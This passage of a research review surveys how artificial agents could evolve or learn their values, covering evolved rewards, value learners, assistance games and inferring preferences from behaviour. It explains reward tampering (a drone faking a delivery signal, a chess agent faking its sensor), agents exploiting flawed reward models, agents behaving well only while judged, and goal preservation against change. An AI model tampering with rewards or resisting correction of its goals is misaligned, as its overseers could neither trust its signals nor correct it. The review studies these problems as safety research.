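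The experiments also included food that drained energy instead of supplying it. In most runs, the weight on this poison also became positive, though smaller than the weight on normal food. These populations still survived, so selection doesn't reliably remove a harmful preference that agents can survive with.

A population can find such a value function when more is at stake, such as its survival. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a population whose reward function initially encouraged a behaviour that threatened its survival. The reward function changed without intervention by the experimenters, so the population gave up the behaviour.

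### Does a fear of deadly things evolve?

Liking food is relatively easy to evolve because an agent can eat many times. Fear is a better test of the 2012 argument. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) start from the same observation as Potapov and colleagues, that "individuals cannot learn from death". They divided their agents into prey and predators and added weights for seeing each kind. A negative weight on seeing a predator acts as fear.

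In three of five runs with standard settings, most of the prey evolved this fear. In the other two, most were attracted to predators and strongly attracted to each other, so they gathered in groups. In one run the prey split into two coexisting lineages, a sociable one and a fearful one that turned away from predators more sharply. The fearful lineage became the larger after more than eight million steps. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had larger mouths, which made them better hunters.

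So evolution can produce a fear of something deadly in agents that have never died. But when Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls, the agents evolved an attraction to the pitfalls in all five runs that they analysed. This happened even though touching a pitfall took away 10 units of energy, and prey typically needed to keep 10 to 20 units to survive.

The likely reason is that food piled up around the pitfalls, so an agent that went near them found more to eat. Well-fed agents could survive a collision, and some survived three or four, but many died there. Like the taste for the second berry, the attraction still helped agents reproduce.

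What helps an individual can also destroy its population. In one run, large-mouthed predators evolved a strong reward for eating and caught so many prey that the prey population collapsed. The predators then died out too. In most of the surviving runs with such predators, the reward for eating became negative, which may have prevented overhunting.

*Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) reports a similar conflict. Its simulated creatures get a bonus of 0.2 for dividing, which can reinforce division even when repeated division harms the population. A creature that dies of background causes receives no learning update from its last action, so only selection can respond to those deaths.

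Since each agent's success depends on what the others do, evolution may never produce a final reward function. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* argues that selection slowly aligns rewards with fitness, but that there is no clear fixed point when all the agents keep changing. For example, a level of fear that suits prey when predators are slow becomes too low once the predators get faster.

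### Language models that write the rewards

In recent work, language models have replaced random mutation. *R^2E* (2026) keeps an archive of reward functions written as code. After each round of training, a language model combines parts of the two best-performing functions and makes some changes. Every part must correspond to a recognisable behaviour, such as approaching a goal or avoiding collisions.

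*EvoRS* (2026) revises a reward system while a single model is still training on it, so successive versions of the reward take the place of generations of agents. At regular intervals, the method checks how the current system scores the model's latest responses. If something looks wrong, it proposes alternative reward systems, compares their effects and continues training with the best.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, go furthest in leaving the goal open. Their system at Google DeepMind starts with three or four reward programs and no task. It trains one agent on each program and then tests every agent on every program. One language model uses the results to propose what kinds of reward to try next, and a second writes the code.

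A reward program survives if the agent trained on it gets the highest score on it and beats random behaviour. If agent A scores 5 on its own reward but agent B, which trained on a different reward, scores 7 on it, A's reward is removed. The rule keeps rewards that agents can learn in the available time and that require a skill at which no other agent in the population is better.

A simulated running robot learned to gallop backwards, crawl and jump on the spot. In a card world, early rewards were for sorting cards and later ones were for patterns involving prime numbers. By the end, the agents' behaviour was 1.8 times as diverse, on the measure Bolouri and colleagues used, as in a version without the planning model. They also tested the skills on ten card tasks chosen in advance. A controller trained for 10,000 episodes to switch between 15 of the evolved agents won about 62% of comparisons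 with agents trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes.

This result comes from three runs in each of four simulated worlds, so it shows that the method can work but not how far it will scale. The survival rule does not favour rewards that are good for anyone. Bolouri and colleagues warn that outside controlled simulations, automatically generated objectives could lead to unintended goals and reduce human oversight. They recommend human approval before any such agent is used in the real world.

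### The price in lives

Evolution needs many lives. In the simple berry example, 1,023 agents die before only one is left with a taste for a berry that kills half of its eaters each generation. If the berry killed only 1% of them per generation, the same change in the odds would take about 690 generations. At 0.1% it would take about 6,900, and in a small population chance would probably matter more than the berry. The search for a good reward in the world of boxes tested 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments each, which comes to 10.8 million lifetimes, not counting the different learning settings the researchers tried.

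Many lives are easy to simulate, but a simulation contains only the dangers that somebody put into it. An engineer who programs a deadly berry already knows it is deadly. Evolving agents in the simulation can still show how strongly an agent should dislike the berry, which may be hard to guess, as with the thirst penalty of 0.04. But it can't reveal that real berries are poisonous if the simulated ones aren't.

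Even a realistic simulation may not produce the right values. When Kanagawa and Doya made their arena smaller, food became so easy to find that agents lived for about 120,000 steps on average instead of 6,300, and the reward weights hardly evolved. Their later paper mentions Darwin's observation that Galápagos finches, which had evolved without predators, did not fear people. A universal agent is supposed to cope with any computable environment, so its inherited rewards will always be wrong for some environments.

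A population also faces a version of the single agent's problem, because a danger that kills everyone at once leaves no survivors to select. Kanagawa and Doya excluded two of their seven runs with pitfalls because the agents had gone extinct. They could start another run after an extinction, which would be impossible for a population in the real world.

### What the evolved agent wants

An agent with an evolved reward still maximises that reward rather than the fitness it was selected for. Suppose we put the worm-eating bird in a world where a new worm appears in front of it at every step. It would get a reward of 0.147 per step for staying and eating, but about 0.89 for walking around and repeating only actions it last took ten steps ago. So it would walk away from an endless supply of food, because its reward suits corridors where the next worm is always somewhere else.

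Likewise, selection would work against agents that use a delusion box to fake their rewards only if such boxes had existed in the environments where the agents evolved, and if the agents that used them had left fewer descendants. Evolution therefore makes the gap between the signal and the goal small in familiar environments, but doesn't remove it.

### Where the fitness function comes from

In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) thinks that evolution could be a reasonable way to find rewards without designing them by hand, though it might take a long time. But he asks where the fitness function would come from. In the formula for optimal rewards, the fitness function $F$ is an input that no agent's experience changes, so the designer has moved the fixed standard from inside the agent to outside it.

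This matters fairly little when the goal is survival. Agents that die leave the population whether or not anyone has defined "dead", so in the real world nobody would have to write $F$. Simulations are less natural because someone has to choose formulas for birth and death. Kanagawa and Doya had to tune theirs, and doubling the energy that agents use just to exist led to extinction in nine runs out of ten.

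Friendliness, the other goal that Potapov and colleagues discuss, has no such natural criterion. Someone has to judge which agents behaved well and should reproduce, and an agent that behaves well only while being judged would pass. Mathewson expects people to remain the source of rewards, because they ultimately decide whether an agent's behaviour is intelligent or meaningful.

Evolution also leaves each agent with a value function that was fixed before its life began, which can be a disadvantage. The strong reward for movement in two of Kanagawa and Doya's runs may help a newborn that has never found food, but it makes an experienced agent waste energy for the rest of its life. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that rewards may need to change as an agent grows up.

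## How can an agent learn its values during its life?

An agent whose values change during its life needs a rule for how they change. Dewey proposed one in 2011. His value learner starts with several candidate utility functions and a probability that each is right, and its designers specify what counts as evidence for or against them.

### Several utility functions at once

In slightly simplified notation, the value learner takes the action

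$$a_k := \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far and $h$ is a complete history that could follow from it. The outer sum weights each of these complete histories by its probability, assuming the agent chooses its later actions in the same way. The inner sum averages the scores that the candidate utility functions $U$ give the history, weighting each candidate by its probability given everything that happens in $h$.

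The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. One candidate utility function gives 1 if the sandwich arrives at the customer's home and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for the workplace. To add some numbers, suppose both are equally probable at first. The drone can check the customer's calendar, which is right 90% of the time, but doing so lowers its utility by 0.1.

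If the drone flies to either place without looking, its expected score is 0.5. If it looks and the calendar points to the home, the home function has a probability of 0.9, so flying there has an expected score of 0.9. Subtracting the 0.1 penalty for looking leaves 0.8.

The drone has to use the probabilities it will have after looking at the calendar. If it used its present ones, either destination would score 0.5 whatever the calendar showed, and looking would only lower the score by 0.1.

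A second drone instead maximises reward, and gets 1 when a "delivered" signal arrives. Both drones could also send the signal themselves without leaving the depot.

| Plan | Value learner | Reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to one place without looking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Look at the calendar, then fly | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stay at the depot and send the signal | 0 | 1 |

The value learner gains nothing from the fake signal because neither candidate gives any points for a sandwich at the depot. AIXI is also uncertain about what brings reward, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but it would count the fake signal as a success. (The value learner's advantage depends on candidates that can tell from the history where the sandwich is, and somebody has to write those.)

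*Value learners & wireheading* also observes that the formula is simpler than it looks. The inner sum depends only on $h$, so we can give it a name:

$$\bar{U}(h) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

$\bar{U}$ is an ordinary utility function that never changes, so the value learner is a special case of Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI as long as $\bar{U}$ is continuous. The designer fixes the rule of evidence, $P(U \mid h)$, and the list of candidates in advance. This can make the design much easier, since the drone's designer doesn't have to know where the customer is, only that calendars are informative.

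The design also works badly when the agent can plan only a limited distance ahead. No real agent can consider complete histories, but one that looks only $N$ steps ahead will want its later self to keep the original end point instead of looking $N$ steps ahead from its new position. A commenter on the post compares it to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. Two years later he will start to worry about the repayment, so his best plan includes a way to stop himself from worrying.

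### Rewards that only start the process

Potapov and Rodionov took up Dewey's idea in 2013 but complained that it lacked technical details of how to achieve safety. In their own proposal, they argued that the only purpose of rewards is to get the learning of values started. This reverses the view in a standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that the only purpose of estimating values is to get more reward.

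For this the agent needs something to attach values to, which AIXI's world-models don't provide. Potapov and Rodionov have it look for a representation, a program $S$ that can rebuild any piece of the agent's experience from a short description $q_i$. The best representation minimises

$$\ell(S) + \sum_i \ell(q_i)$$

where $\ell$ is length in bits. Suppose an agent has 1,000 camera images of a hospital ward, and each takes 50,000 bits to store on its own, or 50 million in total. A program of 1 million bits that contains the general look of beds and people might reduce each description to 5,000 bits, for a total of 6 million. The short descriptions then record little more than which beds are occupied and who is standing where. They serve as the agent's generalised states.

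At first the agent simply maximises reward. As it does so, it estimates how much reward it can expect after taking each action in each state. It then fixes these estimates, makes them part of its value function, and pursues the states that score well, partly or completely ignoring new rewards.

Later discoveries could lead the agent to replace its representation of the world, which would break the links between the old states and their values. The agent therefore keeps its first representation and builds another on top that describes sequences of the old states more generally. By then, its teachers no longer have to give it rewards. They can respond to bad behaviour by bringing about states the agent already dislikes, from which it learns more abstract values. Potapov and Rodionov compare this to raising children, and admit that they can't prove it is safe.

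New people keep being born, so the agent can never finish its model. It therefore learns and acts throughout its life, rather than in the two separate stages Hibbard had proposed. Potapov and Rodionov expected its values and abilities to advance together, because both depend on the same growing model.

### Remembering a danger after the teacher has left

They tested a much simpler version in small artificial worlds, using a common learning method called SARSA. The agent keeps a table of expected values $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. After each step, it corrects the entry it has just used:

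$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value it now expects from the next step on, minus the value it had expected before.

At the end of a sensitive period, the agent stores a copy of the table, $Q'$. From then on it adds a term to every reward:

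$$r + (1-\gamma)\,\gamma_m\, Q'(s,a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ converts a long-run total into an amount per step. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a steady reward of 1 has an expected value of 10, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 1. The other factor, $\gamma_m$, sets how much weight the memory gets.

Each world had a single starting state followed by ten layers of five states. The agent moved down one layer per step and returned to the start after the last layer. Every move brought a random bodily reward between 0 and 1. One state in the last layer was dangerous, but the bodily rewards didn't reflect this. During the sensitive period, the agent also received a "social" reward of −100 for the action it took in that state. Afterwards, Potapov and Rodionov reshuffled all the bodily rewards, so the agent had to explore again.

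With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma_m = 1$, the remembered value of the dangerous action would be about −95, so taking it would bring an internal penalty of about 9.5, far more than any bodily reward could offset. A move that always leads to the dangerous state would have a remembered value of about −85, which would also discourage the agent one step earlier.

| World | Social rewards continue | Social rewards stop, nothing remembered | Social rewards stop, values remembered |
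|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has a fixed result | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Results partly random | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Partly random, always leading to nearby states | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The table gives percentages for how often agents took the dangerous action, but it is unclear what they are percentages of. They can't be percentages of all actions, because a penalty of 100 on 78% of actions would give an average reward of about −78, and Potapov and Rodionov report an average of −1.14 for the agent listed at 78%. That average implies a dangerous action about once every 50 to 90 steps. The comparison between agents is still clear, and those that remembered did about as well as those whose teacher stayed.

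The test was easy, however, because only the bodily rewards changed after the sensitive period. The dangerous state stayed in the same place, so the agent could rely on its old table without generalising. It could also visit the dangerous state many times while the teacher was there. A teacher can thus get around the problem of death by punishing the agent for something that would otherwise kill it.

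### Internalising the teacher

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) gave an agent a similar upbringing, but it learned to predict the immediate reward the caregiver would give instead of storing long-run values. After the caregiver left, the agent used these predictions as its reward.

The agent had to reach a green square on a small grid with obstacles. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and the caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, an ordinary agent soon stopped going there, since moving now brought only penalties. The agent with the internal model kept going to the square as before.

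An immediate reward is easier to carry over to a new place than a table of long-run values. "The green square is good" remains true in an unfamiliar maze, even though the route to the square is different. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from only their internal rewards did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning, and about as well as agents that still had a caregiver.

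But the internal model can be wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward kept rising after the caregiver left, while the agent reached the green square less and less often because it had found loops that its faulty model rewarded. An agent like this can go wrong even without a delusion box, by exploiting mistakes in its model of what the caregiver wanted. More time with the caregiver helps, since each doubling of the number of rewards cut the model's error by about a factor of ten. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent is ready to be independent when the burden of another lesson would outweigh the improvement to the model.

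Other rewards can also outweigh remembered values. Potapov and Rodionov's agent adds its memory to its other rewards, so a bodily reward of 20 would outweigh a penalty of 9.5, though their bodily rewards never exceeded 1. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) addresses this weakness. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton proposed that AI should care for us as a mother cares for her child, and Balogh argues that the machine must first learn to care as a child does.

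Balogh's agent has tasks of its own, but people around it sometimes ask for water and must get it within two steps. A "mother" network supervises the agent at first and then leaves. The agent learns from this network to rate each action between 0 and 1 according to the worst harm the agent would have to accept afterwards. If at least one action scores 1/2 or more, the agent may choose only among such actions, however much reward the others would bring. Multiplying rewards by the rating wouldn't be enough, because an action rated 0.2 with a reward of 100 would still beat an action rated 1 with a reward of 3.

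In one situation, the water is poisoned and the agent has two steps left. Continuing its own task harms nobody yet, but leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it, so that choice scores 0.2. The agent passes only if it replaces the water immediately. In a second small world, where the agent chose what to say to people, it completed all 270 conversations without saying anything harmful, even after further learning had moved its internal representations of harmless and harmful replies closer together.

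Balogh proved that the veto holds however large the agent's own rewards become, provided its world-model is correct and later learning can't alter the veto. The proof covers only small worlds whose structure the designer declared in advance. The designer also fixes what counts as harm, so the agent learns to foresee harm but not to recognise new kinds of it. Balogh argues that some such definition must come from outside the agent, because if neither its objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person, swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" doesn't change what it learns.

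### Wanting what somebody else wants

Supervising an agent's values constantly may be difficult, so Potapov and Rodionov preferred an agent that could find out by itself what people want. AIXI can already model other people as part of its environment, but modeling them gives it no reason to care about their goals. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) shows this difference in a simulation where one agent can pass food to another. The agent rarely passed food when it could only see its partner's energy level. When the partner's state also affected its own, it learned to keep both of them fed.

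Potapov and Rodionov therefore changed the form of the agent's world-models. Each model now contains a separate program for every other agent, along with a guess at that agent's history, and a program for everything else. They call this an "ethical bias". It makes worlds that contain other agents easier to describe without excluding any world, because a model with no other agents is still allowed.

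Whether an agent selects such a model depends on the model's length. Suppose an agent shares its world with a second agent it can't see. A model without the second agent treats its effects as noise and needs, say, 0.5 bits per step to record what happened. A model that includes it might need only 0.1 bits per step, plus 2,000 bits once to describe what the second agent wants. After 5,000 steps, it becomes the shorter model. In Potapov and Rodionov's simulations, the two-agent model also started out longer and ended up much shorter. But they supplied the correct model and didn't test whether an agent could find it, or how it would compare with a model that included the wrong values for the second agent.

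Their next agent tried to discover these values by experiment. It repeated an action in a given state for a while and counted how often that state came up again. If the state came up more often than with other actions, it concluded that the second agent liked the action. A robot could learn this way that people prefer a door to be open, because they come through it more often. The first agent then added these estimates to its own reward. The second agent did almost as well as when the first could see its rewards directly, and better than when the first was selfish.

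This method assumes that others return to what is good for them. But the people who return to a slot machine most often may not benefit from it most. Potapov and Rodionov assume "mature" agents with good values, but this assumption does not explain how the learner would recognise such an agent.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes a shortcut that needs no such experiments. An agent learns to predict its own rewards, then applies the same predictions to what it sees happening to somebody else. This gives the right answer about the other's rewards if both have the same reward function. If they don't, the agent learns only what it would have wanted in the other's place. For example, a robot that likes having a full battery might predict that its owner wants to be charged too.

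### How much does behaviour reveal?

People are often still finding out what they like, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards. They assume only that the learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero.

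In the simplest case, the observer can find the best action by assuming the learner's latest choice is the right one. Its total loss is then at most 1 greater than the learner's. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can reliably find out how good the actions are. For example, someone who settles on thrillers may behave the same whether they like comedies nearly as much or hate them.

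This is a serious limitation for an agent that adopts people's values, because it will have to make trade-offs. If one person wants the window open and another wants it closed, the agent needs to know how much each of them cares, not just which they prefer.

Occasional mistakes make this easier to learn. Suppose the learner chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where $R(a)$ is its reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently the learner picks the better action. If $\beta$ is 1 and the learner chooses thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, their rewards differ by $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that estimates based on such frequencies become accurate on average, even if the learner's own estimates of its rewards are wrong at first. However, the observer has to know $\beta$.

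Behaviour also can't directly reveal what people think of things they have never encountered. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never had the chance to run away from one, but we can confidently guess that they wouldn't want it there, because we know that they value their health. He proposes that machines infer values from other values in the same way. The value of an outcome $o$ is

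$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and each impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$. If having the flu is worth −100 to someone who believes that a vaccination will lower the risk from 10% to 4%, the vaccination is worth 6 to them, even if they don't care about it for its own sake.

If de Font-Reaulx is right, human values are less complex than they look, since many of them follow from a smaller number of basic ones. An agent could also infer that people want to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened, without needing the kind of examples whose absence makes death so hard to learn about. The agent still has to learn the basic values, and to decide what to do when a value rests on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx's example is a person who values smoking because they think it is harmless.

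### Finding out the goal while helping

Some agents can learn values by asking or experimenting as well as by watching. Researchers study this in assistance games, where a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. The assistant does well only if it achieves what the person wants, so it has a reason to learn what that is.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built such a game in a version of Minecraft. The person wants to build a particular house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, while earlier studies had fewer than 20. Each correct block scores 1 point and each wrong one −1.

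A standard learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm uses a neural network to predict the rewards and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for a good plan. With a simulated person, its assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's own building actions from 200 to 158. The assistant also saved real players work, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

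This supports Potapov and Rodionov's view that an agent needn't finish learning people's values before it acts. The assistant can dig the foundations while knowing little about the plan, and the person's reaction to the walls helps it guess what roof they want. But the assistant had trained on many other houses and on a model of how people build, so it started with a good idea of which goals were likely and what counted as evidence for them.

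People's preferences can also change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the person's preference vary from round to round. The assistant sees only the person's action before it responds, and then sees the reward they share. The two therefore have to develop a code in which the person's actions indicate the current preference, even though those actions also affect the reward.

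Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's total reward with $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed code and responses would have earned. Over $T$ rounds, their algorithms fall short of this by an amount of order $T^{3/4}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ if the two agree in advance on how to read sequences of actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10% or 1% per round, respectively, over 10,000 rounds. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two complexity classes are equal, which most experts doubt. The algorithms' guarantees hold only if the sequence of preferences is settled before the game begins, so the assistant can't influence it.

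### Reward as evidence

Dewey left open what should count as evidence about a utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the reward. In its model, a person with the true utility function looks at the state $s$ of the world and sends a reward equal to that state's utility. The agent may have tampered with the channel, so the reward $r$ it receives can differ from the one sent. The agent uses $r$ as evidence about which utility function is true.

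If $B$ stands for the agent's beliefs about states and rewards and $C$ for its beliefs about utility functions, the agent gives an action $a$ the value

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

Unfortunately, this agent just maximises reward. After receiving a reward of 1 in some state, it rules out every utility function that doesn't give that state a utility of 1. The average utility of the state under the remaining functions is then 1, whatever the true utility is. So the agent can raise its expected utility by faking the reward.

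Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that has two candidate utility functions:

| Utility function | Initial probability | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$: losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$: losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can choose either position and make its sensor show any reward. Its best plan is to lose on purpose and make the sensor show a reward of 1. Only $u_2$ fits that evidence, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and gives the plan a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

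To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions that keep the two sets of beliefs consistent. In every state an action might lead to, the agent must expect each reward with the same probability under $B$ as under $C$. If it fakes the reward after losing, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1. But according to $C$, the probability is only 1/3, because that is how likely $u_2$ was. The agent may therefore not do it. For the remaining actions, the formula simplifies to

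$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s)$$

and the reward has disappeared. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your mind about whether there is milk, but seeing it should.

The designer doesn't have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering or be able to read the agent's world-model. In a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions, a reward maximiser always chose to fake the highest reward. The constrained agent derived its initial beliefs about utility from two states that the designers knew to be free of tampering. Under most settings, the constraint allowed only states without tampering.

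Everitt and Hutter proved their result only for an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward. The constraint removes the incentive to tamper, but it does not rule out every faulty sensor. A sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test in a neutral position, where both utility functions predict 0.

They also assume that the reward is correct when the person gives it. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops this assumption. Its agent gets feedback from several evaluators, some of whom approve of whatever it already prefers to do. An agent that followed the majority could therefore learn its own preferences. The paper's agent also occasionally gets a signal it can trust. This signal is too rare to learn a task from, so the agent uses it only to check which evaluators are reliable.

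## By what standard is a learned value function better than the first one?

Everitt and Hutter's agent learns what is valuable from its rewards, but it can't learn whether rewards are good evidence of value, because its designers decided that before it started. Other value learners depend on similar decisions. Potapov and Rodionov's agent relies on whatever its teachers rewarded during its sensitive period, and agents that learn from human behavior take that behavior as evidence of value.

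To replace its value function with a better one, an agent needs a rule for telling which is better. If that rule never changes, the agent still has a fixed standard. If the agent learns the rule, it needs another rule to learn it by, and so on. This is a serious problem for the 2012 conclusion that an agent without much built-in knowledge should learn better value functions during its life.

In Dewey's design, the fixed rule is the designer's choice of what counts as evidence for each utility function. As *Value learners & wireheading* points out, this choice determines which actions and observations can change the agent's values. Suppose the customer in the sandwich example stops updating their calendar. The drone will keep flying to the wrong place, and complaints won't help unless its designer also counted complaints as evidence. If the designer listed only the home and the workplace as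 possible destinations, the drone can never learn that the customer is on a train.

Value learning moves the restriction from the values to the rule for learning them. This can still be a great improvement, because the rule may be much easier to state correctly. For example, "Follow the instructions in this envelope" is equally short whether the instructions take up one line or a thousand pages. AIXI's beliefs also depend on a fixed rule, Bayes' rule applied to the universal prior, and few people would call its beliefs narrow for that reason.

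But a mistake in the rule affects everything the agent learns by it, and no percept will reveal the mistake. For example, an agent that treats people's return visits to a slot machine as evidence that gambling is good for them will become more confident of this as it sees more visits. The reply therefore depends on how much a designer has to put into the rule.

### One umbrella, three explanations

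Ideally, the rule would assume almost nothing about people. It might tell the agent to watch what they do and prefer the simplest explanation, as AIXI does with everything else. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this isn't enough.

They split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$, which includes all of the person's skills, mistakes and biases, turns a reward function into a policy. An explanation fits if $p(R)$ is the policy the person follows. The observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add no information.

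Take a woman who carries an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for doing what she does | Reward for doing the opposite | How she chooses | What a helper should do when it rains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the best action | hand her the umbrella |
| Perfectly mistaken | −1 | 0 | takes the worst action | hide the umbrella |
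| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | follows a habit | nothing in particular |

For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. For example, the viewer who chooses thrillers 73% of the time prefers thrillers if $\beta$ is 1, but if $\beta$ is −1, the same viewer prefers comedies by the same amount and tends to choose badly.

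Simplicity doesn't separate these explanations well. Reversing both the sign of the rewards and the direction of the choice turns an explanation into its mirror image and changes its length by only a few bits. The rational and indifferent explanations in the table are also about as short as an explanation can be, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational".

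A realistic explanation of someone's behavior is probably longer because it has to include their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would have to include such differences.

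This part of the argument is a conjecture. It could be wrong because something in people's heads produces their behaviour, so the true explanation might also be the shortest. Even then, simplicity would hardly distinguish the true explanation from its mirror image. A difference of three bits gives odds of only 8 to 1, and the choice of programming language could decide which is shorter.

An agent that acts on a reward function it has inferred from observed behaviour risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

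They conclude that the agent needs "normative assumptions", which no observation can supply, and compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. But they don't regard the problem as hopeless. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions, and a few of these might be enough to learn the rest from data. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the perfectly mistaken woman. Assuming also that people who carry umbrellas care about something rules out the indifferent one.

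The rule of evidence has to contain claims about people that the agent can't check, so an agent with no built-in knowledge can't learn human values just by watching people. But these claims may be far shorter than a list of everything people value.

### Why an agent would keep its first values

An agent can start learning facts with no preference about what they turn out to be, but it needs some values before it can learn others, because without any it would have no reason to do anything, including learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, argues that these existing values affect how willing the agent is to acquire new ones.

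Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent will try to preserve its goal. His chess robot expects that it would stop winning games if it changed its goal to collecting stamps. Like Hibbard's agent, it judges the change by its current goal, so it refuses. It would also refuse to change its goal to curing diseases, even if everyone else thought that goal was much better.

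Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject this argument. They hold that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to its ends, because that goal is no longer one of its ends. Someone who stops wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational to stop practising.

They may be right about what rationality requires, but this matters little for AIXI or agents with a similar action rule. When such an agent decides whether to change its goal, it ranks all possible futures by the goal it still has. The robot ranks a future without chess low, so it won't choose that future, even if choosing it would be rational.

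The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is an extreme case of this. It can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It could adopt a faster way of searching for plans if it found such a proof, but it could adopt a new goal only if doing so served the old one. Potapov and colleagues objected on practical grounds that an agent that learns from experience can seldom prove anything about its future rewards, so it would rarely improve itself. They suggested developing a theory of "soft" self-optimisation.

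### When is self-modification harmless?

Whether an agent preserves its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose actions have two parts. One part affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the program also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

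- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if no modification could affect them.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

Suppose the agent has ten games left and expects to win eight of them. After the rewrite, it would have no reason to play well and would win none.

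| Agent | Expected score if it leaves itself alone | Expected score if it rewrites its utility function | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | could do either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | leaves it alone |

Everitt and colleagues proved that these results hold generally. A hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value by making itself satisfied with everything. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent begins with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to also acts optimally by its original utility function.

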